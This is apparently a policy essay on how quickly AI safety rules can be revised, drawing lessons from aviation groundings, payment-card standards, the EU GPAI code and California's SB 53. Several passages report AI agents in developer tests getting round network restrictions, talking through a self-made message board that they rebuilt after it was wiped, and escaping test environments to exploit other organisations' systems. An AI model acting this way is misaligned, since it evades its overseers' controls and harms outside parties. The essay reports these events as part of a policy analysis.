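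The repair of the grounded MD-11s took six months. FedEx and Boeing had to develop a new part, according to Kulisch's *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service*. Air Data News' *FedEx resumes MD-11 cargo operations after FAA approval* reports that the first planes resumed commercial flights on 10 May 2026. UPS retired its MD-11s instead. Boeing had warned operators about the component in 2011, according to Transport Topics' *FAA Ends MD-11 Grounding After Boeing Review*. Measured from that warning, the lag was 14 years, because an emergency procedure doesn't shorten the delay before someone decides to use it.

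A quick first response can also be too weak. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive nine days later. According to a memo from the U.S. House of Representatives (2019), the FAA used the directive to tell airlines to revise their flight manuals to help crews recognise and respond to the fault. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* reports that in December an FAA analysis estimated a risk of about 15 accidents over the fleet's service life. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, four months after the directive.

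The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later and kept it grounded for 20 months. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists the events of that period, including tests of new software, trials with airline crews, a certification flight and two rounds of public comment.

| Case | Attack or accident | First change to the rules | Days | Remedy | Days from attack or accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
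| Card payments | 15 October 2014 | 15 April 2015 | 182 | 30 June 2018 (deadline) | 1,354 |
| 737 MAX | 29 October 2018 | 7 November 2018 | 9 | 18 November 2020 (grounding lifted) | 751 |
| MD-11 | Early November 2025 | 8 November 2025 | 7 or fewer | 10 May 2026 (first aircraft) | 183–190 |

All three cases were easier than frontier AI. The SSL flaw was in a published protocol, and a safer version of TLS had existed since 2006. The FAA did not yet know why the MD-11's engine had come off, but it could remove the danger by grounding every aircraft of that type, and it had clear authority to do so.

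The AI incidents of 2026 were harder to fix. In OpenAI's internal tests, agents got round network restrictions and communicated through a message board. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had used and wiped the board, but the agents made a new one within days of the tests restarting. A regulator can't write a reliable remedy into a code if the developer hasn't found one. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can withdraw it.

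Authority is also a problem in the EU, where the GPAI code still lacks the emergency procedure its chairs requested. An emergency power would probably be more useful for stopping a dangerous activity than for adding a new measure to the code. The FAA's experience suggests that a regulator can stop an activity in days even when the remedy takes months or years.

### A fixed annual review

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires a yearly review. The Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains.

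Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the state's Department of Technology must assess the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The department must take account of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies. It should also aim for definitions that a company can apply before training a model and that outsiders can check.

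The department cannot change the definitions itself. It sends recommendations to the Legislature, which can pass a new law or do nothing. The first review had apparently not appeared by early December 2026. The state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists only the January deadline.

A yearly review cuts the mean lag by six months compared with a two-year cycle, if the department keeps to its schedule and the Legislature acts each time. The American agencies in the survey by McCray and colleagues often failed to show that they had carried out the reviews they promised.

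Earlier proposals would have gone further. California's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the bill's main definition every year through binding regulations. An early version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. According to an analysis from the California State Assembly, lawmakers replaced that power with the annual report to answer opponents' concerns. That concession made the law harder to update.

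The review is also narrow, since the three definitions determine who has duties under SB 53 but not what those duties are. The Act leaves the content of the duties partly to the companies, as the GPAI code does. Large developers must update their own safety frameworks every year, as the law firm ZwillGen (2025) notes, and they don't need the Legislature's approval to do so.

### Stable duties and fast annexes

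A legislature can shorten the process by keeping general duties in one text and changeable details in another, as American aviation law does. eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* contains a general framework from 2002, and the FAA adds a separate directive whenever it finds an unsafe condition in a product. Six days after the FAA banned the MD-11 from flying, it issued another emergency directive that extended the ban to DC-10 models (FAA, 2025), without changing the framework.

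The drawback is that an annex can contain decisions as important as those in the main text. A directive can ground an airline's whole fleet. California's lawmakers showed the same concern when they refused to let the Attorney General redraw the scope of SB 53. Splitting the text makes revision easier, but somebody still has to start it. The European Commission, for example, has apparently not used its power to amend the AI Act's compute threshold.

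The annex can also belong to another organisation. The payment card council told companies in a bulletin to move to a secure version of TLS "as defined by NIST", so the requirement could follow NIST's advice without a new edition of the standard. This works well while the two bodies have similar aims. If NIST made a mistake or changed its priorities, card companies would be following a decision their own council had not made. The British government rejected a similar arrangement for the telecoms code because it would have bypassed Parliament.

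### Expiry dates

A rule with an expiry date, or sunset clause, lapses unless somebody renews it. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a conference report from a research centre on risk, cites American tax breaks for wind and solar power, which Congress had to revisit periodically. An expiry date limits how old a text can become, but it doesn't make revision faster. If a code expires after three years and its replacement takes 16 months to prepare, work has to begin by the time the code is 20 months old.

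The same report describes a rule that such a clause might have caught. When manufacturers first cast metal parts, regulators required extra metal to allow for uncertainty about the parts' strength. Engineers now understand casting well, but the requirement remains. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that a similar rule for 3D-printed metal parts would cancel many of the technology's benefits.

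The main danger of an expiry date is that a useful protection lapses because lawmakers are busy or cannot agree. They may also renew an old text unread to avoid a gap. If a code has a safe harbour, lawmakers can avoid the first problem by letting only the safe harbour expire while the underlying duty stays in force. Companies would then have a reason to ask for an up-to-date code, and the regulator would be under pressure to produce one. Small firms would suffer most if it missed the date.

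### Triggers

A trigger starts a review in response to an event instead of on a fixed date. California had a triggered review and a scheduled one in progress in late 2026, and the triggered one finished first. After AI models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in other organisations' systems, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The results appeared on 18 November, about four months after OpenAI disclosed its incident and six weeks before the first scheduled review under SB 53 was due.

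The triggered review also covered much more. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the review recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's development. It also proposed powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. These are recommendations, so it is not yet known how long they will take to come into effect.

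An incident can trigger a review only if somebody recognises it. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Anthropic found its own first three cases only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to scan about 141,000 test transcripts. A rule that relied on incident reports would have triggered a review two months late in the first case and might never have triggered one in the others.

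Capability thresholds can trigger a review before any harm occurs. Stock exchanges use a simple version, halting trading when prices move by an amount fixed in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the exchanges wrote this rule "when everyone was calm", so nobody has to make the decision in a panic. But AI capability is harder to measure than a share price, and METR's tasks can no longer reliably measure the newest models. A threshold set too low would also trigger reviews faster than the regulator could finish them.

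Incidents can make reform politically easier. At the conference IRGC reported on, Kenneth Oye, who had worked on the survey with McCray, argued that regulators often need a clearly defined event before the public will accept a reform. He also noted that reforms after a crisis are sometimes piecemeal or slow.

### The case against speed

**Unstable rules.** Companies invest more readily when they know what the law will require. Oye said that firms dislike variability and worry that each revision will make rules stricter. When the payment card standard changed often, companies that had just adapted to one version had to start on the next. A regulator can reduce this work by changing only the provision that has failed, as the council largely did with SSL, and by giving existing systems longer to comply than new ones. But the extra time leaves customers exposed, and in the case of SSL it lasted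 for years.

**Less consultation.** Dickinson argues that when formal rulemaking becomes too difficult, agencies turn to guidance and informal enforcement, which are less transparent and less accountable to voters. The FAA partly addresses this by taking comments after it issues an emergency directive, which it can then amend. But by then airlines have grounded their planes, and an agency may be reluctant to admit that a drastic order was wrong. Taking comments afterwards is easier to defend when the first measure is temporary and delay could lead to deaths. It would have been harder to defend for Ofcom's hash-matching measure, which Ofcom fast-tracked but still consulted on.

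**Advantage to organised firms.** A short deadline favours companies with lawyers and technical staff ready to respond. Dickinson argues more broadly that large technology companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, because each has much to gain while the losses are spread thinly across everyone else. Slow revision doesn't remove this advantage. Oye observed that established firms tend to prefer existing rules, which suit the companies that have survived under them. When the payment card council extended its deadline, it thanked restaurant, retail and hotel associations, among others, for their feedback, but no consumer group. Regulators could pay for independent experts or invite the people at risk to comment, whichever timetable they use.

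**Legal challenge.** American agencies can skip consultation only for "good cause", and opponents can challenge a weak justification in court. If they win, the delay could be longer than under the normal procedure. Suppose an emergency amendment takes three months, but a court suspends it immediately and annuls it a year later, and the regulator then needs 16 months for an ordinary revision. The total is 31 months. On these figures, the emergency route is still faster on average if the chance of losing is below about 46%. An agency that can cite an aircraft crash as evidence can expect a better chance of winning than one relying on a disputed forecast.

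**Immature methods.** Dickinson writes that regulators of fast-moving technology end up "codifying answers before the questions have even stabilized". A code that names specific tests of AI models is an example, because those tests go out of date quickly. Early rules can also discourage companies from trying something better. But Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that waiting for better evidence could leave society exposed to serious risks.

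The Carnegie report proposes requiring evidence first. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose how it works, so that officials can check their claims and write better rules later. This is a reasonable way to avoid writing a bad method into the rules, as long as the evidence arrives before the harm. When a danger is immediate, a temporary ban like the one on the MD-11 requires less technical knowledge than a detailed code.

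### Slowing the technology instead

Some AI executives propose shortening the lag by slowing the technology. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to improve frontier AI more slowly, though he opposes a general pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Amodei published in November, outlines legislation that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. It would also include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training.

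Ninety days is short compared with most of the processes for changing a code.

| Process | Days | Share that a 90-day wait would cover |
|---|---|---|
| FAA emergency directive on the 737 MAX | 9 | All |
| GPAI code, last drafting round and assessment | 143 | 63% |
| Payment card standard, from POODLE to the new version | 182 | 49% |
| UK telecoms security code, from consultation to issue | 320 | 28% |
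| Median process time of the pooled revisions | about 490 | 18% |

During one 90-day wait, a regulator could issue an emergency order or publish guidance, and a company could update its own safety framework, but nobody in these examples could have finished revising a code. The proposal would do more if the waits added up. If a company built a much stronger model every six months and each wait delayed the next model by the full 90 days, the gap between models would grow to about nine months, and fewer than two new models, instead of nearly three, would appear during a 16-month revision. The real effect would be smaller because the company could continue its research with older models while it waited.

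*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports Amodei's view that slowing capability gains could allow another year or two for safety research and testing. His aim is broader than giving regulators time to write, but a year or two would also cover most of the process times in the table.

Gan, an economist, models several ways of pacing AI, including a nine-month lag on the models that companies use for research, which is three times Amodei's upper figure. In the model, extra time helps only if safety research turns it into protection, and nobody has measured how productive that research is. One policy puts all computing power into safety research before resuming development. It cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even when safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to work, but customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. The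 75% figure and other key inputs come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results are best read as an illustration of the trade-off.

The model also separates the danger of building a stronger AI model from the danger of using the current one. A pause removes only the first danger, and only while it lasts. Rules for released AI models would therefore still need updating during a pause, including rules on who may use them and how companies report incidents.

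David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Dickinson's argument about large technology companies makes the charge somewhat plausible. Risk assessments and outside tests take up a smaller share of a large company's revenue than of a new competitor's. The wait supports the charge less, since it would probably fall hardest on the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Limiting the duties to large developers, as SB 53 mostly does, would weaken the objection further.

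Competition is a more serious obstacle. Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that each company can slow its own work but not its rivals', and the same is true of countries. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A single 90-day wait fits within that lead, but repeated waits might exceed it unless the rival also slowed down or the extra safety work made later development faster.

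There is little public evidence for choosing a waiting period of 60 days, 90 days or any other length. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that laboratories publish how long they take to build a system and how long to check it. If checking a new model properly took 150 days, for example, a 90-day wait would end with the work three-fifths done.
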